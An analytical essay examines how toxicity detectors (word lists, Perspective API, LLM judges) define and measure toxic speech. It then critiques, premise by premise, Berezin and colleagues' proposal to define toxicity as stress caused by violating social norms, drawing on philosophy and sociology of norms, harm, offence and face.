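# Defining toxic speech as a violation of social norms

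## What toxicity detection measures and what a social norm is

Toxicity detection is the automatic scoring of written messages for rudeness, abuse or hatred. News sites use it to sort reader comments, platforms to decide what to hide, and researchers to track hostility across millions of posts. AI developers use it to clean training text and grade what their models write. "Toxicity" is an umbrella term, and the people who use it have never agreed on what it covers. In 2023, Sergey Berezin, Reza Farahbakhsh and Noel Crespi proposed that speech is toxic when it causes stress by breaking accepted norms of morality or communication. To judge that proposal, readers need to know what existing detectors measure and what a norm is.

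### Word lists, classifiers and LLM judges

The simplest detector flags any message that contains a word from a list of profanities and slurs. Word lists take little computing power and anyone can inspect them, but almost any list would flag a friendly message such as "Holy shit, you are perfect!" *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 30,000 news comments that human raters had not found toxic and found offensive terms in 1,381 of them. A language model identified the terms, because a rule-based search did worse. A list containing those terms would wrongly flag all 1,381 comments. It would also fail to flag "nobody would miss you if you left", which contains no objectionable word.

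Developers therefore moved to classifiers trained on human labels. Most of these use only the text of a message, without information about who wrote it, to whom or where. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs how the best-known one, Perspective API, was built. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and the developers merged the ratings into one label. Software then converted each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and the developers trained a neural network to predict the label from the sequence of these lists. The output is a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, so a comment scoring 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one scoring 0.6.

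Like the word list, Perspective misclassified the compliment "holy shit, you are perfect!", giving it a toxicity score of 0.83 although every rater in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found it not at all toxic. When Perspective put the chance of toxicity at 90%, the study's participants agreed only 45% of the time. Words that name a group can also raise the score, because they appear often in the training data's abusive comments. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports a score of 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% for the same sentence with "a French man" in place of "a Black woman".

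The newest method is the LLM judge. A developer gives a general-purpose large language model (LLM) a definition and a comment, and the model classifies the comment. The developer doesn't have to collect labels first and can change the definition by rewriting the prompt. LLM judges make different kinds of errors from earlier methods. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labels "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Across 1.25 million news comments, Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven LLMs tested over-flagged comments containing "you".

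Besides wrongly flagging some comments, the bias can distort research findings. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often than opening comments do, so a researcher who relied on Haiku would report that toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. In the human labels, it falls by 0.12 points. Showing Haiku the comment being replied to made the false rise larger.

LLM judges can do much better than this. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) covers conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An older detector, ToxiShield, tended to flag isolated frustration without taking the surrounding discussion into account. Reviewers checked 5,000 conversations that an LLM had labelled and found 11 errors, 7 of them among the 200 it had labelled toxic. This count somewhat understates the LLM's overall error rate,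 because the 5,000 were drawn from what remained after a second program had picked out the cases where the LLM was likely to be wrong.

### Perspective's definition and its troubles

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 as a service that scored text sent by other programs. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The second condition reflects how the project began. According to Rieder and Skop, the project grew out of a meeting with women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign, and its developers concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations. They also cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users had chosen not to post something after seeing someone harassed.

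One company's definition of toxicity became the standard mostly because of circumstances, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Perspective arrived just as Germany began to require platforms to remove clearly illegal content and as academic work on hate speech detection was growing quickly. It was free, came to cover 18 languages, and returned a single, easily understood score in a tenth of a second. It also carried Google's name, and the *New York Times* used a moderation tool built with Jigsaw. Researchers then built Perspective into benchmarks for language models, so anyone who wanted comparable results had to use it too. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models and 29 that use it to filter the models' training data.

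They also argue that Perspective was never fit for this role. Their most telling point is that the public definition of toxicity differs from the instructions given to raters. By the definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make someone leave. The instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, describe a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The definition requires both conditions, while raters could apply the label to a comment that met either. A crude joke that everyone enjoys qualifies for the label without meeting the definition, and so does a polite but endless lecture on copyright law that drives people away. A more charitable reading of "otherwise" treats rudeness as one way among several of driving people away. Even then, a rater who found a comment rude had no need to consider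 whether anyone would leave. The classifier learned from these labels, so its score does not estimate what the definition describes.

Critics also object that toxicity detectors ignore context. Perspective receives a short text without its sender, target or thread, and the crowd workers also rated each comment in isolation, so an insult gets the same score whether it is aimed at an old friend or a stranger. *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos, 2021) observes that posts whose perceived toxicity depends on the conversation are rare in the datasets. A detector that ignores the conversation therefore loses little on the usual tests. But in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, raters found a higher proportion of comments toxic when they could see the context.

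Hartmann and colleagues also dispute the behavioural claim that toxic comments make people leave. Their main evidence is an experiment in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022). For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of its users. Those users spent less time on the platforms, when they should have spent more if toxicity repelled people. *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025), by one of the researchers, reports that the experiment had 742 participants and that daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%. In a companion survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments.

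This does not show that people like what they see. In the same survey, some toxic posts lowered welfare, measured by how much money people wanted for reading similar posts again. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study in which Bluesky feeds showed people less contentious material without reducing their enjoyment. The definition is also about staying in a particular discussion, and time spent on a site is a poor proxy for that.

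Some people do leave after receiving toxic comments. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed 57 million comments on editors' personal talk pages and compared editors who had received a toxic comment with similarly active editors who had received an ordinary one. On the English edition, a toxic comment was associated with a loss of about 1.2 active days over the next 100. Newcomers who received one after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue editing. The researchers acknowledge that a wider dispute could have caused both the comment and the departure, but surveyed editors also say that harassment made them stop. Taken together, the two studies most likely show that targets withdraw while onlookers click. If so, "likely to make someone leave" describes a relation between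 a comment and a particular reader, which a score for the text alone cannot capture.

Jigsaw's Perspective service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with migration. Perspective's definition will remain in use after the service closes. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and Yue used Perspective's definition in the prompt that had Claude models rate comments from 0 to 100.

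The concepts measured in other datasets are no clearer than toxicity. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) compared definitions from 23 papers and found that they overlap heavily. "Shut up, you clown" is offensive, uncivil and toxic on most of them, but it is not hateful, since hate speech targets people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. A calm paragraph arguing that some ethnic group should lose the vote is hateful even though it contains no rude words. Researchers often treat the labels as interchangeable anyway. Wang and colleagues, for instance, pooled comments that raters had not labelled toxic in one dataset, not labelled offensive in another and not labelled hateful in a third, and called them all benign, though a comment can be nasty without being hateful. Treating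 the labels as interchangeable can lead to inaccurate measurements. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's scores, compared with human judgements of incivility, never got above 0.33 on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

### What makes a rule a social norm

"Rude", "disrespectful" and "unreasonable" all mean falling short of some standard, which Perspective's definition doesn't specify. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a precise account of what such a standard could be, first set out in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Suppose a forum for beginning photographers has the rule "criticise the picture, not the person who took it". For Bicchieri, this is a social norm of the forum if enough members know the rule and have a *conditional preference* to follow it, meaning that they want to follow it if they hold two beliefs.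 The *empirical expectation* is the belief that enough other members follow the rule. The *normative expectation* is the belief that enough other members think one ought to follow it, and may be ready to punish those who don't. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of her later book, *Norms in the Wild*, summarises the account in the same terms.

A forum member who would never insult a beginner, whatever everyone else did, is acting on a moral conviction, because the preference is unconditional. A member who holds back only while others do is following a norm, and may well start trading insults once they become common. The norm can survive for a while even if nobody obeys it, because members would still prefer to be civil if they could count on others to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* makes the related point that people's behavior matches what they think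 one should do only when they both have this conditional preference and believe that others will conform.

An accepted norm is one in force in the group, and it doesn't require members' private approval. For example, a member of the photography forum may find it far too soft but still hold back because they know what the others expect.

Norms rest on beliefs about other people, and those beliefs can be wrong. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, surveyed 1,090 Americans, who guessed on average that 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. The figure from Reddit data was about 3%. It rose to 33% at the most lenient threshold they tried, which is still below the guess. Participants also underestimated how widely other Americans shared their wish for less harmful content. They therefore expected more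 violations and less disapproval than there were, and in Bicchieri's account both mistaken expectations weaken a norm. Her account implies that this should make people ruder, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether it does.

Social psychologists make a related distinction between *descriptive norms*, what people in a group commonly do, and *injunctive norms*, what the group approves or disapproves of. (Bicchieri's use of "descriptive norm" is narrower, since people must also prefer to do the thing because others do it.) The two can differ. Swearing may be constant in a game's chat channel while most players wish it would stop, and a program that learned what is normal there by counting words would classify the swearing as acceptable. Conversely, everyone on the photography forum writes in lower case, and a newcomer who uses capitals breaks the pattern without bothering anyone. A definition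 of toxicity as norm violation therefore has to refer to injunctive norms, or it would count merely unusual behavior as toxic.

### Harm and offence

Breaking a rule is different from hurting someone. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and that other people's dislike of an opinion is not such a harm. His example of harmful speech depends on context. The opinion that corn dealers starve the poor should be left alone in a newspaper, but a speaker who delivers it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment, even though a text-only classifier would give both the same score.

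Joel Feinberg distinguished harm from offence in two books from the 1980s, *Harm to Others* and *Offense to Others*. He held that to harm someone is to wrongfully set back their interests, such as their health, livelihood or standing. Offence is an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust, shame or annoyance, that a person resents someone else for wrongfully causing. It usually passes when its cause does. Either can occur without the other. A bus passenger who has to look at an obscene T-shirt for ten minutes is offended but not harmed. Someone whose colleagues spread a false rumour in a private channel may lose a promotion and never learn why, and so is harmed but not offended. Feinberg thought the law may sometimes restrict offensive conduct too, but only after weighing how intense and lasting the offence is, and how easily people could have avoided it, against the value of the conduct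 to the person engaging in it and to everyone else.

Perspective's definition involves both offence and harm. A reader who finds a comment rude but keeps reading is at most offended, while a Wikipedia newcomer who wanted to contribute and gives up has had an interest set back, which is harm. The public definition requires elements of both, but the raters' version joined them with "or", so either was enough. Stress, which Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi use in place of leaving, is harder to classify. A minute's irritation is offence in Feinberg's sense, while stress that lasts long enough to make someone lose sleep or work is harm.

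## The argument from broken norms to harm, premise by premise

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023), in *On the definition of toxicity in NLP*, consider it a serious fault that Perspective's definition includes no measurable quantity. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Developers of a machine-learning model need a target, such as a price or an animal's species, to check the model's predictions against. "Rude" and "disrespectful" make poor targets because people apply them so differently. Berezin and colleagues instead propose stress, which laboratories can detect in saliva, heart rate or pupil width. They use social norms to connect stress to speech.

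They make the argument quickly and informally. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The main aim of toxicity detection is to save people from stress, so developers should measure how much stress a message causes.
2. People react to words through what they know of the words' meaning and of how acceptable the words are under their morality and norms of communication.
3. Societies make norms to prevent what causes people stress.
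4. People feel stress when someone breaks those norms.
5. Therefore toxic speech causes stress by contradicting accepted morality and norms of communication.

The conclusion then becomes the definition of toxic speech as speech that "causes stress by contradiction of accepted morality and norms of communication", given the situation and the surrounding conversation.

### Testing the premises

Sparing people stress is a plausible main aim for a news site's comment section, but it fits other settings less well. A calm paragraph arguing that some ethnic group should lose the vote may cause no stress on a forum where every reader agrees with it, and a moderator may still want to find it. Many other messages are stressful but don't call for moderation, such as a hospital's letter about a biopsy or a bank's refusal of a mortgage. The definition correctly excludes the biopsy letter because the letter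 breaks no norm. This is the best reason for including norms in the definition, and it doesn't depend on any theory of where stress comes from. But including norms also makes the definition harder to apply than the appeal to laboratories implies. Cortisol, a stress hormone, can rise after a frightening letter as well as after an insult, so a saliva test cannot show that a broken norm caused the stress.

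The premise about words draws on research into how people learn the emotional colouring of a new word. According to Berezin and colleagues' summary, people infer it from the intention or attitude of speakers who use the word, its effect on listeners, or the nature of the thing it refers to. The nature of the thing has little to do with acceptability, since "tumour" is an acceptable word that few people hear calmly. Acceptability does matter, though. In *Dutch taboo norms*, which covers 672 Dutch words, ratings of how taboo a word was accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings of how insulting it was. The exceptions were mainly sexual terms, such as the words for "orgasm" and "sperm", which people consider taboo but rarely use as insults. The correlation also doesn't show whether forbidding a word makes it insulting or people forbid words that already insult.

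The claim that societies make norms to prevent stress is the weakest of the four premises. It explains norms by the good they do, which social scientists call a functionalist explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a standard objection, that the existence of a norm does not show that it is there to serve a purpose. Norms mostly arise unplanned from how people deal with one another, and many are harmful, inefficient or widely unpopular. Norms that discriminate against women and minorities can last for generations while causing stress to the people who must follow them.

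Some functionalist accounts do come close to what Berezin and colleagues need. The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley argued in 1959 that a rule such as taking turns spares two people a costly round of threats and promises each time they want different things. "Costly" can plausibly be read as "stressful". But this account covers only some norms, and Berezin and colleagues cite a different source, *The dynamic nature of social norms* (Van Kleef, Gelfand and Jetten, 2019), which describes norms as clarifying expectations and making coordination easier. A rule about which side of the road to drive on does both, whether or not anyone adopted it to reduce stress.

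Many norms protect nobody, or protect only the powerful, so breaking one is not necessarily bad. The definition can therefore count harmless or even admirable speech as toxic. For example, where servants have to call their employer "sir", a servant who uses the employer's first name contradicts an accepted norm and may well cause stress.

There is better evidence that people feel bad when others break norms. *The social dynamics of breaking the rules* (van Kleef, Wanders and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of queues in which people were upset when someone pushed in, even if the intruder joined behind them and so did not delay them. *Deviancy aversion and social norms* (Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that people felt more negative about norm violations after an experiment heightened their aversion to broken patterns. Material loss explains neither result, so a broken norm seems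 able to upset people by itself.

However, being upset isn't always the same as being stressed. According to van Kleef and colleagues, observers mostly react with anger and blame, and to a lesser extent with anxiety and fear. Sometimes they are impressed. In one series of experiments, participants judged people who put their feet on the table or dropped cigarette ash on the floor to be more powerful than people who behaved properly. In another experiment, participants gave more power to someone who stole coffee from the experimenter's desk than to someone who was invited to take it, but only if the thief offered them some. According to AICE, a research centre at the University of Amsterdam, van Kleef and others dispute the assumption that people uniformly disapprove of norm violations in a newer theory paper. Observers may also go along with the violator or actively support them. The definition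 allows for all this because it counts only violations that cause stress.

In a 2025 version of their proposal, Berezin and colleagues added another source for the link between violations and stress, but it measures stress in the person who broke the norm rather than in the people affected by the violation. Vaswani, Esses and colleagues (2022), in *Cultural Differences in Fear of Negative Evaluation After Social Norm Transgressions*, asked 410 people in the Toronto area to recall a time they had partied, rate how inappropriate their own behaviour had felt, and fill in questionnaires about depression, anxiety and stress. People who felt more strongly that they had broken a norm tended to report more stress, with a correlation of 0.55 among South Asian participants and 0.38 among White participants. The researchers chose parties because students in a pilot study, when asked about a transgression,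 had mostly described drinking and partying. Only 1% of the transgressions in the pilot involved harming or harassing someone.

The study measured distress in people who had broken norms, and the distress of someone who regrets getting drunk is poor evidence of how a person feels after a stranger calls them an idiot. The transgression may not even cause the distress, since anxious people may judge their own behaviour more harshly. The 2023 definition also doesn't specify whose stress counts. A mourner who accidentally swears at a funeral and is mortified has caused stress by contradicting a norm, even if everyone else present found it funny.

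### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

Even if all four premises are true, and breaking norms and toxic speech both cause stress, it doesn't follow that toxic speech causes stress *by* breaking norms. Pollen and colds both make people sneeze, but colds don't do so through pollen. Berezin and colleagues would need to add that speech causes stress only, or at least mainly, by breaking norms.

Their own evidence counts against this. They list several causes of a bodily stress reaction, including unfair treatment, which breaks a norm, and criticism and self-criticism, which need not. For example, an examiner can fail a student politely. They also write that insults threaten people and their reputations, and that stress is the reaction to the threat. This explains why insults are stressful without appealing to norms. Their source for this explanation, *Do People Get Used to Insulting Language?*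 (Struiksma, De Mulder and Van Berkum, 2022), separates the norm violation from the threat. It says that insults go against a universal moral rule not to harm others and *also* threaten a person's face or reputation.

The two routes usually coincide, since most insults both break a rule and damage someone's standing, but either can occur alone. A referee who truthfully and politely tells an employer that an applicant once failed a licensing exam has broken no rule, yet the applicant will still be stressed. The queue study involved a broken rule with nobody's reputation at stake.

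The later version of the argument has a similar gap. *Toxicity Detection Should Measure Contextual Harm, Not Text-Intrinsic Badness* (2026), a revision by Berezin and colleagues of their 2025 paper, appeals to appraisal theory, a psychological theory on which stress arises when people judge that an event threatens their goals, values or social standing. A broken norm threatens values, but goals and social standing can be threatened without one. Berezin and colleagues nevertheless move directly to the claim that communication becomes harmful when people interpret it as violating significant expectations. "Expectation" could be read broadly enough to cover all three kinds of threat, but then it would no longer mean a norm. For example, a chess player may have expected to win, but an opponent who says "checkmate" breaks no norm by defeating that expectation.

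From this and other research, they conclude that an account of toxicity must be sensitive to context, factor in how people respond, and still apply when someone rewords a message without changing its meaning. These requirements are sensible, but a definition of toxic speech as "speech that threatens someone's social standing in its context" could meet them just as well without mentioning norms.

The premise about the purpose of norms further weakens the argument. If societies make norms to prevent what causes stress, then some speech must cause stress before any norm forbids it. People have a rule against punching because punches hurt, and they would hurt without the rule. But breaking the rule also gives the victim a grievance, so a more modest claim survives, that breaking a norm adds to the stress of an insult. Experiments can test how much it adds. Struiksma and colleagues found that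 reading insults in a laboratory, with no real speaker behind them, produced no more arousal in skin-conductance measurements than reading compliments did. Hostile words alone may therefore cause little bodily stress, but this doesn't show whether a broken norm or a threatened reputation would add the stress.

Cases in which a group permits insults do not decide between the norm account and the reputation account. In "the dozens", a verbal contest among African Americans, players insult each other's families, mostly their mothers, under well-recognised rules. *'Pressure creates diamonds'/'fire refines gold'* describes the game as amusement for some players and onlookers, although the same words from a stranger would start a fight. The norm account explains this easily, since the players are following the rules. The reputation account explains it too, because nobody takes a line about someone's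 mother as a statement of fact. The article also presents the game as a way of developing a thick skin against racist abuse, and it is hard to see how it could do that if permitted insults did not hurt at all.

Cruelty that a group's norms permit is a harder case for the norm account. In a school where everyone, including the teachers, thinks it fine to mock a stammer, the mockery breaks none of the school's norms, but the child who stammers is still miserable. Berezin and colleagues could appeal to the norms of the wider society, but they would then need a reason to prefer those norms to the school's.

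Another logical problem is that Berezin and colleagues turn a causal claim into a definition. They first present it as a finding that toxicity causes stress by contradicting norms. That claim is about a kind of speech people can already recognise, and it could be false. A few lines later, they define toxicity as causing stress in this way. Evidence that a vicious remark hurt for another reason would then no longer count against their proposal, because the remark would not qualify as toxic.

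Defining something by its cause can be legitimate. Doctors first recognised scurvy by its bleeding gums, and now define it as the disease that a lack of vitamin C causes. But they first showed that the vitamin cured patients who plainly had scurvy. Berezin and colleagues (2023) did not do the equivalent, which would be to collect remarks that nearly everyone calls toxic and show that the stress goes away when the norm does. They can still stipulate the definition without the causal argument, but then they need to show that it sorts messages more usefully than rival definitions.

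### The case against rival definitions

Berezin and colleagues make part of that case in a 2026 version of their paper, where they sort existing definitions into four families and object to each.

Harm-based definitions identify toxic speech by the damage it does. Berezin and colleagues object that these leave "harm" too vague and may include distressing acts that society needs, such as a health inspector's report that shuts a restaurant. The norm-violation definition excludes the report because accepted norms permit it. But the definition protects necessary acts only when accepted norms permit them. In a police force with a code of silence, an officer who reports a colleague's brutality breaks an accepted norm and causes great stress. Feinberg's more precise account of harm handles this case better, because the report doesn't wrongfully set back the colleague's interests.

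Content-based definitions classify a message by what it claims or advocates. The objection to them is that they risk treating legitimate disagreement as hate speech, but some already guard against this. Meta's rules, which Berezin and colleagues describe in an appendix, prohibit direct attacks on people over protected characteristics such as religion, as distinct from attacks on ideas or institutions. A norm-based definition could protect dissenters less than Meta's rules do. In a devout community, a polite argument that God does not exist may break an accepted norm and upset nearly everyone who reads it.

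Their most convincing objection is that lexical definitions miss abuse that contains no slur. The norm-violation definition avoids this problem in principle, since "nobody would miss you if you left" breaks the norms of most groups.

Definitions based on dignity count speech as toxic when it degrades people. Berezin and colleagues worry that these definitions confuse degradation with legitimate criticism, and a cartoon of a minister as a pig shows why the two are hard to separate. But a dignity-based definition lets us condemn the calm paragraph about taking away an ethnic group's vote, even on a forum where every reader welcomes it. Under the norm-violation definition, the paragraph isn't toxic on that forum, because it breaks no norm and causes no stress there.

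All four objections point to cases that a definition gets wrong, and the norm-violation definition gets the police officer, the atheist and the welcome racist paragraph wrong. It is clearly better than word lists, but compared with the other three families it trades one set of errors for another. Berezin and colleagues observe that the same message can be legal, removable under a platform's policy, and toxic in one dataset but not in another, without anyone being inconsistent, because courts, platforms and researchers have different priorities. If that's right, it isn't obvious that they all need one definition. Berezin and colleagues answer by separating measuring toxicity from deciding what to do about it, so that institutions can share a measurement and still apply different policies.

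### From accepted norms to perceived violations

In their 2023 paper, Berezin and colleagues use examples to show that context matters. They argue that moderators should not ban a British person for announcing a "fag break", meaning a cigarette break, but should ban someone who uses "fag" as a derogatory name for a gay person. They make the same point with "nice", which once meant "foolish". This is a good objection to word lists, but it gives little support to a definition based on norms in particular, because "fag" has two meanings and any definition that considers what the speaker meant would lead to the same decisions. A harder case is a gay American who has never heard the British usage and takes the word for a slur. The reader feels stress, but it is unclear whether the smoker has contradicted an accepted norm. The smoker plainly has not done so on a British forum, but may have on an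 American one if members expect each other to avoid the word whatever they mean by it.

The later wording leads to a different answer. In 2025, Berezin and colleagues described toxicity as "a context-dependent function of stress" and still presented their framework as objective. Their 2026 version, now called the Contextual Stress Framework (CSF), defines a message as toxic when an audience perceives it as violating "relevant moral or interactional norms" and it induces stress or disruption. They specify that the violation is perceived rather than objective. The smoker's remark is therefore toxic for the American reader, at least until someone explains it.

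They use two new examples to separate toxicity from a speaker's words and intentions. One is a hostile message in a language the recipient doesn't understand. The recipient perceives no violation and feels no stress, so the message isn't toxic in that exchange, however much profanity and malice it contains. The 2023 wording gives the same result because it also requires stress. This result is reasonable for judging whether the message upset anyone, but it seems wrong for deciding what to do about the sender, who tried to abuse someone and failed only because of a language barrier.

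The verdict can also change later if the recipient runs the message through a translation program or another member of the forum knows the language. Berezin and colleagues can treat each of these as a new communicative event with a new audience, but a moderator who sees the message first has to guess which events will follow. A message can also harm a target who doesn't understand it. A post in Hungarian that urges people to send false complaints to someone's employer could make that person lose their job, even if they can't read Hungarian.

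The other example is a flirtatious joke that the speaker means kindly but the recipient finds inappropriate because of the difference in power between them, the setting or something that happened earlier. Suppose a manager makes such a joke to an intern, in an office where everyone else considers this normal. Under the 2023 wording, the joke contradicts no norm that the office accepts, so it isn't toxic however distressed the intern is. Under the 2026 wording, the intern's perception counts. The same goes for the child with the stammer, provided the child sees the mockery as wrong. This is the main gain from the change, since the people whom a group's norms fail to protect are often those who most need a moderator's help.

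The new wording also has practical advantages. Researchers can ask readers whether a message seemed to break a rule, which is easier than establishing what a group's rules really are. The wording also specifies that the stress must be the audience's, so the mourner's private embarrassment is no longer enough to qualify.

The 2026 definition has a drawback, which is that it no longer gives anyone grounds for saying that a reader is mistaken. Suppose a man mentions his husband on a cooking forum and upsets a reader who thinks such remarks improper. Under the 2023 wording, the remark is fine if the forum accepts it, whereas the 2026 wording makes it toxic for that reader. Berezin and colleagues average over the audience, so one offended reader among a thousand would barely change the overall score, but the score would be high on a forum full of such readers. Keeping policy separate allows a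 moderator to leave the remark up, but the moderator then needs a standard from outside the definition for deciding which perceptions deserve a response.

The causal link between violation and stress has also weakened. The wording of the 2026 definition still requires stress or disruption to result from the perceived violation, but the accompanying formula requires only a perceived violation and some stress, whether or not one caused the other. Suppose a doctor swears while reading out a terrible test result, and a patient's relative perceives a violation and feels intense stress. The formula would score the swearing as highly toxic, although the test result caused nearly all the stress.

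Adding "or disruption" loosens the definition further. A post revealing that a forum's treasurer has stolen its funds will disrupt the forum, and members who believe in settling such matters privately will see the post as a violation of the forum's norms.

With these changes, the definition resembles the one that Berezin and colleagues set out to replace. Perspective's definition combines a judgement that a comment is rude with the likely effect that the reader will leave. Berezin and colleagues combine a judgement that a message breaks a norm with stress or disruption, and they suggest withdrawal as one sign of disruption. The important difference is that they tie both the judgement and the effect to a particular audience in a particular setting.

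The 2026 wording also leaves unclear which norms the audience must perceive as broken. The formal definition of toxic speech still refers to "accepted" norms, while the formula gives each member of the audience a separate set of norms. An *endorsed* norm is a rule that a person approves of, whether or not it is in force, and people can endorse rules that they know their group does not accept. The intern may believe in a rule against flirting at work and know that the office has none. If perceiving a violation means thinking that someone has broken the group's rules, the intern perceives none and the joke isn't toxic. If it means thinking that someone has broken the rules one believes in, the joke is toxic, and the cook's mention of his husband is also toxic for the reader who objects to it.

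## How groups set and enforce rules of speech

The norm-violation definition makes toxicity depend on a group's rules. Émile Durkheim made the same claim about crime in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), arguing that acts are crimes because they shock people, not the other way around. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), he described crime as an act that offends "certain very strong collective sentiments" and asked readers to imagine a society of saints, where small faults that other people overlook would cause as much scandal as crimes do elsewhere.

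If toxicity works like crime, moderators can never get rid of it. Removing the worst messages may just lead members to object to milder ones. On a forum where everyone is scrupulously kind, "did you even read my post?" may upset members as much as an obscenity does elsewhere. Durkheim similarly thought that as people came to respect individual dignity more, lawmakers began to punish insults and slander that they had once ignored.

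Durkheim used "crime" to describe how a group reacts to an act, without judging whether the group was right. He therefore accepted that Socrates was a criminal by the standards of Athens, even though Socrates's independent thinking served the city and humanity. "Toxic" is harder to use in this neutral way, because people who call a message toxic usually mean that it is bad.

The American sociologist Howard Becker applied the idea to deviance in general in *Outsiders* (1963), arguing that deviance exists only because a group forbids something and then labels certain people outsiders for doing it. Because groups enforce rules selectively, Becker distinguished breaking a rule from having others think you broke it. A "secret deviant" breaks a rule unnoticed, while a "falsely accused" person follows the rules but is treated as a violator.

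Under both versions of the norm-violation definition, a violation that nobody notices is not toxic, because it causes no stress. The versions differ when a reader mistakes an acceptable remark for a violation. For example, if a smoker on a British forum mentions a "fag break" and an American reader takes it for a slur, only the 2026 wording counts the remark as toxic for that reader.

### Face, and how an insult damages it

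Durkheim and Becker explain what makes an act an offence, but not why an insult hurts its target. The sociologist Erving Goffman explained this with the concept of "face", which *Interaction Ritual* (1967) defines as the positive social value that people claim for themselves through how they present themselves in an encounter. For example, a woman who joins a forum for electricians and answers questions about wiring is claiming to be competent. She has face as long as the others treat her answers as an expert's. Someone who replies "did you learn this from a cereal box?" rejects her claim in front of the people she made it to.

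On Goffman's account, this can hurt her in several ways. She has grown attached to her image of herself as an expert, so she feels bad when it fails. She may worry about her reputation, and if she gets visibly flustered, that embarrasses her further. She may also fear that the others will take her loss of face as a sign that they needn't consider her feelings in future. That fear is reasonable on a forum, where newcomers can still read the reply months later.

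Goffman's account connects two explanations of why insults hurt, that they break a norm and that they threaten a reputation. Face consists of attributes that the group approves of, so the group's standards determine what the woman can lose. The cereal-box joke would hardly matter on a forum where nobody cares about wiring. The joke also breaks a rule of considerateness, found in most groups, that people should protect one another's face. But she can lose face without anyone breaking that rule, for example if a courteous inspector finds her wiring dangerous. Goffman's work therefore supports the view that social standards shape what hurts, which is a weaker claim than that people are hurt because someone violated a norm.

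How much an insult hurts also depends on who says it and why. People can call themselves idiots without losing face, but they lose face if they let others do it freely. Goffman distinguishes between innocent gaffes, deliberate insults, and offences that a speaker foresees and accepts as a side effect, such as a reviewer's harsh comments on a manuscript.

What happens after an offense also matters. In Goffman's standard sequence, someone challenges the offender, the offender offers an apology or excuse, the offended person accepts it, and the offender shows gratitude. If the critic explains that he was mocking the manual the electrician had quoted, she may recover her face entirely. If he refuses to back down, she can retaliate or leave in a visible huff, which Goffman considers damaging ways of saving face. Perspective's definition requires that a comment be likely to make someone leave,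 so it covers only one of these responses. An insult may instead start a week-long fight in which neither person leaves.

### Breaking harmless rules

People notice many rules only when someone breaks them. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, Garfinkel (1967) used this fact to study the assumptions behind ordinary conversation. In his "breaching experiments", students deliberately broke everyday rules and recorded what happened.

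In one experiment, Garfinkel asked 49 students to behave like boarders in their own homes for 15 minutes to an hour. They had to be polite, use formal address, avoid personal matters and speak only when spoken to. Nine couldn't carry it out. Harvey's *Researching the Real World* (2012) reports that some of the other students' families reacted with shock, embarrassment or anger, and some relatives asked whether the student was sick. One student embarrassed his mother in front of her friends by asking whether she minded if he had a snack from the refrigerator. Relatives called students impolite, although the students were being more polite than usual. Things returned to normal once the students explained themselves, but most families were not amused, and one student's sister asked for no more experiments.

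Asking family members for permission to take a snack injured nobody, yet it seems to meet the definition of toxic speech as a norm violation, because it broke the families' norms of communication and caused distress. Requiring a minimum level of distress would exclude the mildest cases, but some families were very angry, so those cases might still qualify.

Berezin and colleagues could reply that the families were upset by what they thought the politeness meant. A son who suddenly addresses his mother like a landlady may seem angry with her or seem to be mocking her. This is plausible, and it would account for why things returned to normal after an explanation. But it weakens their causal claim because, if so, the apparent coldness upset the mother more than the broken rule did.

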